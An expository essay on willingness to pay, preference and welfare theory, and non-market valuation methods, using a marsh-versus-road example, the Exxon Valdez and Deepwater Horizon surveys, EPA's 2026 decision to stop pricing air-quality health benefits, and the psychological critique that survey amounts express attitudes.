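# Willingness to pay, welfare and the inference of human preferences from behaviour

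## Willingness to pay, preferences and welfare orderings

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most that a person would give up to obtain a good or avoid a loss. Economists use it to put money values on things that have no market price, such as clean rivers, the survival of a species or a slightly lower risk of early death. Governments use those values in cost-benefit analysis, which compares policies by the sum of their gains and losses in money. The United States Environmental Protection Agency names WTP as its preferred measure of benefits in its guidelines for analysts (EPA, 2024). The practice rests on a theory of preference that economists and philosophers worked out over the twentieth century. Machine learning researchers draw on the same theory when they try to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Critics doubt that the amounts express preferences at all, or that a person's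 values fit on one scale.

Suppose a town of a thousand households has a marsh on its western edge, and the council must decide whether to run a road across it. The road would shorten the drive to work and to the regional hospital, but it would destroy the marsh, which soaks up floodwater, filters the water that reaches the town's wells, and gives hunters and birdwatchers somewhere to go. Herons nest there, and some residents who have never visited would be sorry to lose them. The council could also build a longer and slower road around the marsh, but it mostly argues about whether to keep the marsh or build the direct road.

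### Preference and utility

A preference is a comparison that a particular person makes, such as when a birdwatcher in the town prefers the marsh to the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes this from the impersonal claim that the marsh is better, and from liking marshes, which involves no comparison. The basic relation is "at least as good as", written ≽. If the birdwatcher holds that A ≽ B but not that B ≽ A, she strictly prefers A. If she holds both, she is indifferent.

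The birdwatcher's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she holds at least one to be at least as good as the other. She can be indifferent between two options and still meet this condition, but not if she has no view on how they compare. She may be able to close some gaps in her preferences just by reading the hydrologist's report. Other gaps could close in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Some may never close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Such cases often involve incommensurable values, which have no common unit of measurement.

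Preferences are transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C. The best-known argument for transitivity goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose a resident strictly prefers the marsh to the long road, the long road to the direct road, and the direct road to the marsh. If he starts with the marsh, he would pay a little to exchange it for the direct road, a little more to exchange that for the long road, and a little more to get the marsh back. He would then have what he began with and less money. This "money pump" works only if he will pay at every step regardless of what he has already paid, and that assumption is controversial.

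Indifference can fail to be transitive. Nobody can tell the marsh from the same marsh less one square metre, so a resident might be indifferent each time the council removes a square metre, yet still prefer the whole marsh to none. (The encyclopedia's example uses a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last.) Many economists nonetheless treat full transitivity as a requirement of rationality, regardless of how people actually behave.

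A utility function, u, assigns each option a number so that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. If there are finitely many options, a person's preferences have a utility function if and only if they are complete and transitive, a standard theorem that appears in the Columbia University lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*. Completeness and transitivity are enough because we can score each option by counting the options it is at least as good as, including itself. If a birdwatcher ranks the marsh above the long road and the long road above the direct road, the three options score 3, 2 and 1.

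The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many options. Suppose a resident ranks every combination of marsh and money by the area of marsh, and uses money only to break ties. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but if both area and money can vary continuously, no standard utility function represents it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* credits this result to the economist Gérard Debreu. Economists call preferences like hers lexicographic, after the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter before considering the second.

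In its basic, ordinal form, a utility function adds convenience to a ranking but no information. Scores of 300, 20 and 1 describe the birdwatcher's preferences just as well as 3, 2 and 1, but a function lets an economist use calculus to find the best option that a budget allows. Earlier economists used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, and thought people preferred whatever gave them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure that quantity, and economists came to treat the ranking as basic and the number as shorthand for it.

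Measuring strength of preference requires further evidence, usually from choices among gambles. We can set the birdwatcher's utility at 1 for the marsh and 0 for the direct road. If she is indifferent between the long road for certain and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the marsh and a 30 per cent chance of the direct road, then the long road scores 0.7. Differences between scores are now meaningful, provided that she values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. The zero and the unit remain arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so we cannot yet compare her 0.7 with a neighbour's.

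### Two sums of money

Money offers another way to get numbers out of a ranking. Let m be the money a person has, and let w equal 1 if the marsh survives and 0 if the road replaces it, so that u(m, w) is her utility from both together. Suppose first that the road already has its approval, so that the birdwatcher's starting point is a town without a marsh, and that a payment from her could reverse the decision. Her WTP is the payment that leaves her as well off as she was before the reversal:

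u(m − WTP, 1) = u(m, 0)

Now suppose that the marsh is safe and the council asks her to give it up. Her willingness to accept (WTA) is the least she would take to give up a good or put up with a loss, and it is the compensation that leaves her as well off as she was with the marsh:

u(m + WTA, 0) = u(m, 1)

A commuter who wants the road has a WTP for it defined in the same way, with the 1 and the 0 exchanged. Both equations depend only on the person's ranking, since any relabelling of utilities that preserves their order leaves the two sums unchanged. A large part of their appeal is that they turn an ordering, which has no unit, into an amount that has one. EPA adds that the choice of dollars as the unit has no theoretical significance.

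The two sums have different starting points, which matters more when the stake is larger. If the birdwatcher has 50,000 dollars and the marsh is worth as much to her as a 2 per cent increase in whatever money she has, her WTA is 1,000 dollars and her WTP is about 980. If the marsh is worth as much to her as a doubling of her money, her WTA is 50,000 dollars and her WTP is only 25,000. This fits EPA's report that economists expect the gap to be negligible when the value is small relative to a household's wealth and substitutes for the good are available. EPA acknowledges that some environmental goods do not meet these conditions.

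The resident with lexicographic preferences is the extreme case. She would pay everything she has to save the marsh, and no amount of money would compensate her for losing it, so she has no finite willingness to accept (WTA).

Choosing between the measures also means taking a view about rights. The council should ask what residents would accept to lose the marsh if they have a right to it, and what they would pay to keep it if they don't. Analysts often ignore this, and the EPA uses "WTP" as a general term for both.

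Neither sum measures the cost of replacing the marsh. The ecologist H. T. Odum calculated how many barrels of petroleum would supply the energy needed to replace a wetland's services. EPA calls this number economically irrelevant because there is no reason to suppose people would buy the oil for that purpose. Economists define the marsh's value as what people would give up for it, even if an engineer's estimate of the replacement cost is far higher.

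### Words, deeds and goods that nobody uses

Analysts cannot observe a utility function, so they infer WTP from what people do or say. A revealed preference is inferred from what people actually choose. If residents pay more for houses beside the marsh, or drive an hour to fish there, those choices are evidence of what they would give up for it. A stated preference is inferred from what people say they would choose or pay. The main survey method is contingent valuation, which the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes as the construction of a hypothetical market. The questionnaire describes the good, who would provide it and how people would pay, then asks for their WTP or WTA.

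The available evidence depends on the kind of value. Use value comes from what the marsh does for a person, such as giving her ducks to hunt or keeping her house from flooding. Non-use value is the value a person places on a good she never uses. A resident may want the herons to exist although she will never see them, or want the marsh to be there for her grandchildren or for the neighbours who enjoy it. Her non-use value may be as large as a hunter's use value, but it has little effect on house prices or fishing trips. EPA lists several methods for valuing flood protection and water filtration, including some that use observed behaviour, but it lists only stated preference for non-use values.

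### Three claims behind a total

Suppose the council's consultants find 600 households that would each pay 100 dollars to keep the marsh, and 400 that would each pay 200 dollars for the road, on top of their share of the building cost. The totals are 60,000 and 80,000 dollars, so the consultants conclude that the road is better for the town. Drawing that conclusion from the amounts requires three separate claims, which people often treat as one.

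The measurement claim is that the amounts measure what each household prefers. How strong this claim is depends on what a preference is, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a matter of long dispute. Behaviourists, including many economists, take preferences to be patterns in choice, so on their view an amount that correctly predicts what a household would pay fully measures its preferences. Mentalists, such as the philosopher Daniel Hausman, take preferences to be states of mind that combine with beliefs to produce choices. For example, a commuter may support the road because he believes it will save him twenty minutes a day. If it will save him only two, his 200 dollars is a poor guide to how he would rank the outcomes actually available.

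The welfare claim is that satisfying those preferences is what makes the person better off. It differs from consumer sovereignty, the principle by which EPA bases values on the preferences of the people affected rather than the analyst's. One can defer to people's preferences out of respect for them without believing that they always gain by getting what they prefer. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject the welfare claim because people's preferences are not always self-interested and because false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. The resident who would pay to protect herons she will never see, because she thinks the town owes it to them, may be no better off when they survive.

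Defenders of the claim usually refine it by counting only the preferences that bear on the person's own life, or those she would have after careful deliberation with full information. *Preferences* points out that somebody then has to decide which preferences count, which invites paternalism, and that there seems to be no easy way to find out what a person would want under ideal conditions. Rival accounts base welfare on material conditions, or on states of mind such as happiness, instead of preferences.

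Hausman and McPherson themselves propose the weaker view that people's preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for them, whatever welfare turns out to be, when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* also distinguishes what constitutes welfare from what merely indicates it, and on the theories it defends, satisfying preferences constitutes welfare. The distinction matters to the council because someone who treats the amounts as evidence has a reason to set aside the misinformed commuter's 200 dollars, and must ask whether the heron-lover's amount is evidence about her own welfare at all.

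The aggregation claim is that the amounts people are willing to pay can be summed into a ranking for society. In the appendix on economic theory to its guidelines, EPA (2024) states that this summing counts a dollar of gain or loss the same for everyone. Judging whether the result is fair requires a social welfare function, a rule for combining the welfare of different people, and economists have not agreed on one.

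They rely instead on a test that Nicholas Kaldor and J. R. Hicks proposed. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, while the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give up the change. With stakes this small, each household's WTP and WTA will be close. The road's supporters could therefore pay the marsh's supporters about 60,000 dollars and keep about 20,000 of their gain, while the marsh's supporters could not raise the 80,000 needed to compensate them for giving up the road. The road passes, although most households oppose it. Nobody has to pay the compensation, and EPA treats whether anyone should as a separate value judgement for government. If the 400 households are richer than the rest, their 200 dollars may matter less to them than 100 dollars does to the others, but this would not change the totals.

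A welfare ordering ranks states of affairs from better to worse, for one person or for a society. The council needs all three claims to read the consultants' totals as a single welfare ordering for the town. If the measurement claim fails, the totals add up something other than preferences. If the welfare claim fails even in its weaker, evidential form, the totals measure how far residents get what they want, which may differ from how well their lives go. Without the aggregation claim, the council has a ranking for each of the thousand households but not one for the town. Anyone can sort the totals from high to low whether or not the claims hold, so a ranked list of options is no evidence for them. The council may still find the totals useful as one consideration alongside the law and its own sense of fairness.

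A machine that learns from human choices might, for instance, infer a reward function, which is a numerical score that it assumes a person is maximising. It relies on the measurement claim when it treats the choices as a guide to what the person prefers, and on the welfare claim, or the evidential version of it, when it acts on the result to benefit her. If it serves the whole town, it must also choose one action for people who want different things. It then needs some version of the aggregation claim, even if it adds up scores instead of the dollar amounts the consultants used.

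## The case for pricing goods that have no market

Even if the council left the marsh out of its calculations because nobody can say what herons are worth, its decision would imply a limit on the marsh's value. The road is worth 80,000 dollars to its supporters, so if the council keeps the marsh, it acts as though the marsh were worth at least that much, and if it builds the road, as though the marsh were worth no more. Economists who favour pricing start from the general point that every budget and every rule gives up some of one good to get more of another, and so implies a price, or at least a limit on one.

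Prices are hard to keep consistent when nobody writes them down. Suppose one government department refuses to buy guardrails that would prevent one expected death for every $2 million spent, while another buys water filters that prevent one for every $10 million. Moving $10 million from filters to guardrails would prevent five expected deaths instead of one. The government could spot this mistake without a theory of what a life is worth, but it would have to work out both figures.

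A written price also gives outsiders something to dispute. Researchers at Resources for the Future, an environmental economics institute in Washington, examined rules that the first Trump administration was considering repealing. The institute's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* describes their findings about a 2016 rule on emissions from the oil and gas industry. Repeal looked sensible when they counted only industry's savings, but it left society worse off once they included the benefits that would be lost.

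The implied price is a good reason to work out what each choice gives up, but some defenders of pricing infer too much from it. It is not evidence that residents value the marsh at any particular sum. A council might keep the marsh because a statute or an old promise requires it, and the 80,000 dollars is then what the decision cost, which may be far from what anyone would pay for the marsh.

### The price of a constraint

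Planners can calculate one kind of price without knowing anything about residents' tastes. The shadow price of a constraint is the amount by which the best achievable result improves when the constraint loosens by one unit. Say the law requires the town to supply 10 million litres of clean water a day. The marsh filters 2 million of them for nothing, and a treatment plant cleans the other 8 million at 300 dollars per million litres. If C(R) is the lowest daily cost of supplying R million litres, the shadow price of the requirement is the slope of that cost:

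λ = dC/dR = 300 dollars

The town would save 300 dollars a day if the requirement fell by a million litres or the marsh filtered a million litres more. An emissions cap similarly implies a price per ton, equal to the cost of removing the last ton needed to meet the cap.

The 300 dollars measures the water's value only if the legal requirement reflects what residents want. If they would happily make do with 9 million litres, the figure measures what the law costs them, and the water is worth less to them than that. The EPA objects to pricing a wetland by its replacement cost for the same reason. Estimating what the water or the wetland is worth to people requires evidence about their preferences.

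### Trips, houses and jobs

In 1947 the economist Harold Hotelling wrote to the US National Park Service, which wanted to know what its parks were worth to visitors who paid little or nothing to enter. Hotelling pointed out that visitors paid to travel to the parks, and that those who lived farther away paid more. He proposed drawing zones around a park and comparing how often people came from each. Marion Clawson, an economist at Resources for the Future, developed this into a working method about a decade later.

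For the marsh it might go like this. Households in the nearest zone spend 10 dollars on a round trip and make four visits a year. Where the trip costs 20 dollars they make three visits, at 30 dollars two, at 40 dollars one, and at 50 dollars none. If people in every zone have similar tastes, the zones trace out one demand curve, v = 5 − c/10, where v is the number of visits and c the cost of a trip. A household in the 20-dollar zone would keep coming, less and less often, until the cost reached 50 dollars. Its gain from having the marsh to visit is the area under the curve between those two costs:

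½ × (50 − 20) × 3 = 45 dollars a year

The analyst multiplies the value per household in each zone by the number of households there, then adds up the zones. The method goes wrong if keen birdwatchers have moved near the marsh, because tastes then differ between zones. It also goes wrong if visitors stop there on the way to somewhere else, or enjoy the drive. The analyst also has to decide what an hour of a visitor's time is worth, which can change the answer a good deal.

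Economists can also infer the marsh's value from house prices, a method called hedonic pricing. The analyst collects sales records and estimates how the price of a house changes with its distance from the marsh, holding constant other features such as size, age and the local school. If two houses differ only in a view of the marsh and the one with the view sells for 5,000 dollars more, the buyer values the view at roughly that amount. This assumes that buyers notice the feature and can choose among many houses, and that the analyst has accounted for everything that tends to come with the feature. If the streets beside the marsh are also quieter, for example, part of the 5,000 dollars pays for quiet. The estimate applies only to small changes, so it cannot show what the town would lose if the whole marsh disappeared.

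Many of the figures that governments use for the risk of death come from applying the same reasoning to wages. If workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year in return for 500 dollars, they are trading risk for money at 5 million dollars per expected death. Economists call this rate the value of a statistical life. Resources for the Future defines it as WTP for a lower risk divided by the size of the reduction. If 100,000 people would pay 10 dollars each on average to cut their risk by 1 in 100,000, their payments would total a million dollars and prevent one expected death, so the value is a million dollars. It does not measure what anybody would pay to escape certain death.

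Wage studies depend on workers knowing the risks and having other jobs to choose from. The analyst must also separate the effect of danger on wages from the effects of noise, night shifts and other unpleasant parts of a job. A government that applies the result to air pollution also assumes that an elderly person breathing soot values risk much as a roofer does. Researchers can check the wage figures against other evidence, such as what people pay for safer cars or say in surveys. An OECD review in 2025 compared 277 studies of the value of a statistical life from 49 countries.

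### Goods that leave no trace in a market

None of these methods can measure what the herons are worth to a resident who wants them to exist but never goes near them. Carson, Flores and Meade (2000), in *Contingent Valuation*, give the example of a wildlife sanctuary, closed to the public, on land that the government could instead lease for strip mining. All of the sanctuary's benefits are non-use values, which they call passive use values. Methods that rely on behaviour in private markets can detect an environmental good's value only when people make some private purchase connected with it, so they would put the sanctuary's benefits at zero.

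Donations to conservation groups do not make up for the lack of a market. Someone who gives nothing still benefits from what other people's donations achieve, so donations tend to fall short of what the good is worth to people. And, as Carson and colleagues note, these groups often cannot supply the good at all.

An actual referendum could capture non-use value, because people can vote for a tax for any reason. Carson and colleagues allow that votes by elected representatives might sometimes serve too, although politicians tend to bundle one good with others. But few towns hold a vote on a particular marsh at a particular price. In practice, analysts measure non-use value by holding a hypothetical referendum in a survey, which is why the literature so often treats surveys as the only option.

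### A vote on a tax

Researchers arrived at the referendum by trial and error. Carson and Czajkowski, in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, begin the applied history with a 1963 Harvard dissertation in which Robert Davis asked hunters and tourists what a wilderness area was worth to them. He used a bidding game, in which the interviewer raises the price until the respondent refuses to pay it. At an outdoor recreation site, this method was later found to give values similar to those estimated from travel costs. But researchers soon noticed that the interviewer's opening figure influenced the final one, and when they instead asked people directly for an amount, many gave no answer.

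In 1979 Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein offered to buy or sell goose-hunting permits at a stated price, much as a shop does. They chose one price at random for each hunter and recorded only whether the hunter agreed. In one part of the study they bought permits back with real money. The referendum format turns the same question into a vote by asking people whether they would support a programme to protect a marsh if it raised their taxes this year by t dollars.

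One household's answer shows only whether its WTP lies above or below t. Since different households face different taxes, though, the analyst can estimate how support falls as the tax rises. Michael Hanemann, building on Daniel McFadden's theory of choice among separate options, showed in 1984 how to derive welfare measures from such answers. In the simplest version, saving the marsh adds a to a household's utility, each dollar of tax takes away b, and the differences between households that the analyst cannot observe follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. The chance of a yes is then

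P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − bt)))

At the median WTP, half the households vote yes. That happens when a − bt is zero, so the median is a/b. If a is 2 and b is 0.02, the median is 100 dollars. The model predicts that 88 per cent of households vote yes at no tax, 73 per cent at 50 dollars, 27 per cent at 150 and 12 per cent at 200. The units of utility in a and b are arbitrary, but they cancel in the ratio, which leaves dollars.

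The median indicates the highest tax that a majority would accept. Cost-benefit analysis needs the mean, because the town's total WTP is the mean multiplied by the number of households. If the 12 per cent who would vote no even at zero tax are counted as having zero WTP, the mean in this model is ln(1 + exp(a))/b, or about 106 dollars. The gap between the mean and the median is small here, but it can be very large when a few households would pay a great deal. The estimated mean then depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve at prices that few respondents were asked about.

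The votes measure WTP only if respondents understand what they would get and believe that the programme would work. OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter of its cost-benefit manual, therefore advises survey designers to state when the programme would start and how long it would last, and to remind respondents of substitutes and of other uses for their money. If a respondent also believes that the vote might decide the matter and that the tax would be real, she does best to answer truthfully, voting yes when the marsh is worth more to her than the tax. Critics doubt that people answer truthfully when no tax bill will follow, or that they would pay more for a larger marsh. Economists have spent decades testing whether these criticisms are right.

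### Existence value goes to court

John Krutilla, another economist at Resources for the Future, gave the reason for such surveys in 1967, when he argued that many people value natural wonders simply for existing and would pay for the government to look after places they will never see. Economists began surveying people about clear skies in the American southwest, endangered species and wild rivers. In 1979 the US Water Resources Council listed contingent valuation as one of three recommended ways to value the benefits of water projects.

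A court decision then put large sums of private money at stake. The Interior Department's rules for calculating what polluters owe the public for damage to natural resources largely excluded non-use value. In *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), a federal appeals court told the department to reconsider and accepted surveys as a way to measure the loss. A few months earlier, the tanker Exxon Valdez had run aground in Alaska, spilling oil along a coast that most Americans would never visit.

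After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the State of Alaska commissioned a survey from Richard Carson and a team of economists. Interviewers visited about a thousand households across the United States, described the harm to birds, sea mammals and shoreline, and proposed a system of escort ships that would prevent a second such spill over the next ten years. Each household voted on whether to fund the plan through a one-off tax, and the researchers set the amount at random between 10 and 120 dollars. The median willingness to pay was about 30 dollars per household, or nearly 3 billion dollars across some 90 million households. Using the median was cautious, since the mean was higher.

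Carson and Czajkowski compare the figure with what Exxon paid, which was about $2 billion for response and restoration and about $1 billion for a fund to acquire further natural resources. The similarity does not validate the survey, because Exxon settled in 1991 without a court examining the estimate, and because the damage rules require compensation in the form of restoration. The government later adopted a prevention plan much like the one in the questionnaire, and Carson and Czajkowski report that parts of it have since averted several spills.

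People may have voted yes to please the interviewer. To test this, the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago repeated the interviews and had half the respondents write down their votes and put them in a locked box. Carson and colleagues report no significant difference in WTP between the two groups. The experiment addresses only the wish to please the interviewer. Both groups knew that no tax bill would follow, so it can't show whether they would have voted the same way if they had to pay.

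Exxon sponsored a symposium at which economists attacked contingent valuation. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency that deals with damage to coasts and seas, responded by convening a panel under Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics. In 1993 the panel concluded that the method could produce estimates, including of non-use value, reliable enough for a court or agency to use as a starting point in deciding damages. Its conditions included asking a single yes-or-no question in the form of a vote. The OECD credits the panel with much of the method's later growth, and by 2011 Carson's bibliography listed more than 7,500 entries from over 130 countries.

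The panel did not end the argument. The economist Jerry Hausman, who edited the papers from the Exxon symposium, wrote in 2012 that "no number is still better than a contingent valuation number". He preferred to leave the valuation to experts. Carson and colleagues had already asked whose experts would decide under such proposals.

The largest study of this kind followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when a BP well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. Bishop, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Putting a Value on Injuries to Natural Assets*, surveyed a national sample of American households, who voted on a programme to prevent a similar spill at a randomly assigned one-off tax. Some households read a short list of the injuries the programme would prevent and others a longer one, which let the researchers test whether WTP rose with the amount of protection. They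 estimated that average WTP to prevent the longer list of injuries was at least 153 dollars per household, or 17.2 billion dollars for the country. BP had settled with the government the year before the study appeared, agreeing to pay up to 8.8 billion dollars for damage to natural resources, and, as in Alaska, no court ruled on the survey total.

### EPA stops pricing cleaner air

Hausman's view that having no number can be better than having a doubtful one had a large practical test in 2026. Fine particles (2.5 micrometres across or smaller) and ozone damage health and shorten lives. For decades EPA estimated how many deaths and illnesses a rule would prevent by reducing these pollutants, and priced each prevented death at the value of a statistical life. According to Resources for the Future, avoided deaths from the two pollutants have accounted for most of the measured benefits of all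 federal regulation over several decades.

On 12 January 2026 (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026), EPA released a rule on emissions from new gas turbines. In the accompanying economic analysis, EPA (2026) announced that it would stop putting money values on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone until it was "confident enough in the modeling". In the meantime, it would still count tons of emissions.

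EPA cited uncertainty, arguing that single best estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. It particularly criticised multiplying each ton of pollution by a national average benefit, because the harm from a ton depends on local weather, chemistry and how many people live nearby. It also questioned whether to count benefits where the air already meets national standards. EPA did not object in principle to pricing lives or health, unlike critics who think such things have no price.

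The decision left the analysis with savings measured in dollars and emissions measured only in tons. EPA estimated that the rule would save turbine operators between 34 and 87 million dollars, discounting at 3 per cent a year. Most of that comes from thirty years of fuel savings, which depend on a projected gas price and on an assumption that companies will build between two and four of a new type of turbine every five years. The agency's yearly ranges for emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help to form both pollutants, add up to between a net cut of about 765 tons and a net rise of about 220 tons through 2032. So the rule could improve or worsen health, and the effect may be small. The missing prices matter more when comparing the rule with the stricter version that EPA proposed in 2024. Utility Dive reported that the agency had expected that version to cost 166 million dollars and still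 bring net benefits of up to 340 million, partly through better health.

Economists replied that an unpriced benefit counts as zero in the total. Resources for the Future argued that EPA's software had long produced ranges as well as best estimates for both the number of deaths and their value, and that the agency had tested how much its results depended on particular assumptions. The costs were uncertain too, but EPA still reported them in dollars and discussed their uncertainty in six lines. On air that already meets the standards, the institute pointed out that a standard is a policy judgement and that most expert reviews have found no level below which fine particles are harmless. Richard Revesz, an environmental law scholar at New York University, said in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore.

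EPA rejected the charge. A spokesperson told Hirji, in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*, that declining to monetise health effects did not mean declining to consider or value them. According to the Washington Examiner's *EPA denies report it is abandoning measurement of deadliest regulated pollutants*, EPA head Lee Zeldin called the first press report the opposite of the truth, and the agency promised to resume monetising health effects later.

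The law gives EPA some support. The legal commentary *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math*, published on Mondaq, points out that the Clean Air Act mostly directs the agency to set standards without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits, and that the duty to compare the two comes from presidential orders. Leaving out a price therefore does not oblige the agency to treat clean air as worthless. But the economists are right that a net total that includes the costs and omits the deaths is the same as one that prices each death at zero. EPA's complaint about national averages is fair, but the remedy is a wider range of estimates or better local modelling. Even a wide range can show whether a rule is likely to do more good than harm.

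EPA has since applied the approach to larger rules. In February 2026 it repealed the 2024 limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, estimating savings of $69 million to $78 million a year, and again put no dollar value on the health effects. National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) reports that environmental groups and a coalition of states challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington in March. The judges may ask why EPA chose not to use its established tools for estimating health benefits. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026), Zeldin told Congress in May that EPA was working on a more precise method and hoped to produce a number that its science advisers would support.

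In September EPA repealed most of its 2024 limits on greenhouse gases from power plants, and estimated that the repeal would save up to 310 billion dollars (EPA 2026). Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November, estimated that the health benefits lost to dirtier air would be worth more than double those savings, before counting any damage to the climate. The institute used the kind of modelling that EPA now distrusts, so its estimate does not settle how uncertain that modelling is. But the health estimate would have to be more than double the true value for the savings to outweigh the lost health benefits.

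## The case that survey amounts express attitudes

EPA stopped pricing cleaner air because it thought the estimates were too imprecise. Some psychologists have a more basic objection to survey amounts. They doubt that people have a price, in the economist's sense, for a marsh or a rare bird, and if there is no such price, no survey can find it. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, liken the search for the economic value of the whooping crane to measuring the ether, the substance that physicists once believed carried light. On their account, a resident who says she would pay 50 dollars to save the marsh is using a dollar scale to express how strongly she feels about it. If they are right, the measurement claim fails for surveys like the Alaskan one, and the total of nearly 3 billion dollars does not measure what Americans would give up to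 prevent a spill.

### From a picture to an amount

In social psychology, an attitude is a tendency to regard something with favour or disfavour. Kahneman and colleagues take its core to be an automatic emotional response, which may be positive or negative, strong or weak. A question about the marsh calls up a typical example, perhaps a heron standing in drained mud. The picture produces a feeling, and the respondent expresses that feeling on whatever scale the interviewer offers, such as a rating of importance or a sum of money. Any such response, X, has three parts:

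X = A + S + e

A is the feeling, which is common to every scale, S is whatever is specific to one kind of response, and e is error. For example, jurors award higher damages against a large firm than against a small one for the same conduct, although they find the conduct no more outrageous. The effect of firm size therefore belongs in S. The psychologists claim that A accounts for far more of the variation than S does.

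If survey amounts express attitudes, they should rank issues in much the same order as ratings of importance do. They should hardly respond to quantity unless something in the question draws attention to the number, because people picture a single heron however many the question concerns. They should also change with the comparison set, because people judge a thing against others of its kind, which is why a bald eagle seems big and a subcompact car small. A question that brings in something of another kind should therefore change both the feeling and the amount.

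Consumer theory is consistent with the first prediction but not with the other two. If a resident's WTP reflects her ranking of outcomes, she should be willing to pay more for more of a good until she has enough of it, and whether she ranks the marsh above the library should not depend on how she is asked.

### Dollars and ratings

Kahneman and others tested the first prediction in *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (Psychological Science, 1993). They asked people what they would pay to prevent or remedy various threats to public health or the environment, and attributed the threats either to humans or to nature. Across 16 issues, mean WTP correlated highly with the means of other measures of attitude, including a simple rating of how important the threat was. People also said they would pay significantly more when humans had caused the harm, though the effect was not large. For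 instance, they offered more to save seabirds from oil spills than from a new epidemic disease.

In a later, larger study, *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) showed 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum newspaper-style headlines about 37 problems, most with a one-sentence remedy. Some visitors said how much they would contribute. Others rated their support for government action, the satisfaction they would get from contributing, or the importance of the problem. Mean WTP had a rank correlation of 0.84 with both support and satisfaction, and 0.76 with importance, where 1 would mean that two measures put the problems in exactly the same order. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the WTP answers, the rankings correlated with one another at only 0.87, so the other measures could hardly have agreed with WTP much better.

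Kahneman and colleagues also describe a study that used surveys of realistic length, which are closer to professional surveys than one-line headlines are. In it, 190 people answered five surveys on subjects such as wolves and the air over the Grand Canyon, and the rank correlations between amounts and ratings ran from 0.67 to 1.00. They found the same pattern among mock jurors. Across 28 cases of injury from faulty products, the median award in dollars had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the outrage that other people felt and 0.92 with how severely others wanted to punish the firm. A juror setting punitive damages isn't buying anything, so consumer theory doesn't explain the pattern in these awards.

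An economist can reply that preferences for ordinary goods must correlate with attitudes too. Someone who cares more about holidays than furniture will probably rate holidays higher and spend more on them, but she can still have a preference between the two. Any theory in which people pay for what they care about predicts some correlation. The correlation of 0.76 is a little harder for the economist to explain, because the visitors who rated importance had not read what the money would buy. But the remedies were described in so little detail ("support special program to protect the Peregrine falcon") that the people stating amounts also had little to go on except the problem. The correlations fit the attitude model well, but they are weak evidence against the economic one.

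### Changing the comparison

The other two predictions are better tests. Many studies have examined the effect of quantity, beginning with surveys such as the one in which average WTP barely changed as the number of birds to be saved rose from 2,000 to 200,000. Under the attitude model, people may even offer more for a part than for the whole. Kahneman and Ritov's visitors offered an average of $4.97 to help sea turtles on the Mexican coast, but $3.48 when the headline said "reptiles".

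To change what each project was compared with, Kahneman and Ritov asked some visitors to choose between two projects when the budget would cover only one. When the options were free medical check-ups for farm workers at risk of skin cancer and a programme for dolphins, 42 visitors chose the check-ups and 16 chose the dolphins. Among visitors who stated an amount for each project, 40 offered more for the dolphins, 33 offered more for the check-ups and 40 offered the same. Across seven such pairs, 66 per cent of choices favoured human health, but only 41 per cent of the people who gave unequal amounts offered more for the health project. The order did not reverse when both projects concerned health or both concerned nature.

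The model explains this by the comparisons people make. When they consider each problem alone, they compare dolphins with other animals and rate them highly, but they compare skin cancer with other diseases, and it seems fairly minor. They apply the rule that people come before animals only when they see the two problems together. Mock jurors did something similar. Those who judged a single case set a median of $5 million for a business fraud and $2 million for an injury to a child. When jurors judged both cases together, the medians were $500,000 for the fraud and $2.5 million for the injury.

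Michael Hanemann defends the referendum format on the grounds that voting is a familiar task and that survey answers often predict real votes fairly well. Kahneman and colleagues accept this, but say it justifies predictions only about a real referendum with the same wording and context. Such a prediction is good enough for a council about to hold that vote, but much less useful to an analyst who wants to use the survey's value for marshes in next year's budget.

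### Arbitrary anchors

Even if people agreed about how much the marsh matters, they would still have to express that in dollars. Psychologists meet the same problem when they ask people to rate the loudness of tones without telling them what number to give the first one. People tend to agree on the ratios, but some use large numbers throughout and others small ones. Suppose two residents both care twice as much about the marsh as about the library. One offers 20 dollars for the marsh and 10 for the library, and the other offers 200 and 100. The council can learn from either resident that the marsh matters twice as much, but not whether saving it is worth 80 dollars a household, because that depends on whose scale the council uses. A cost-benefit analysis has to determine whether it is worth that amount.

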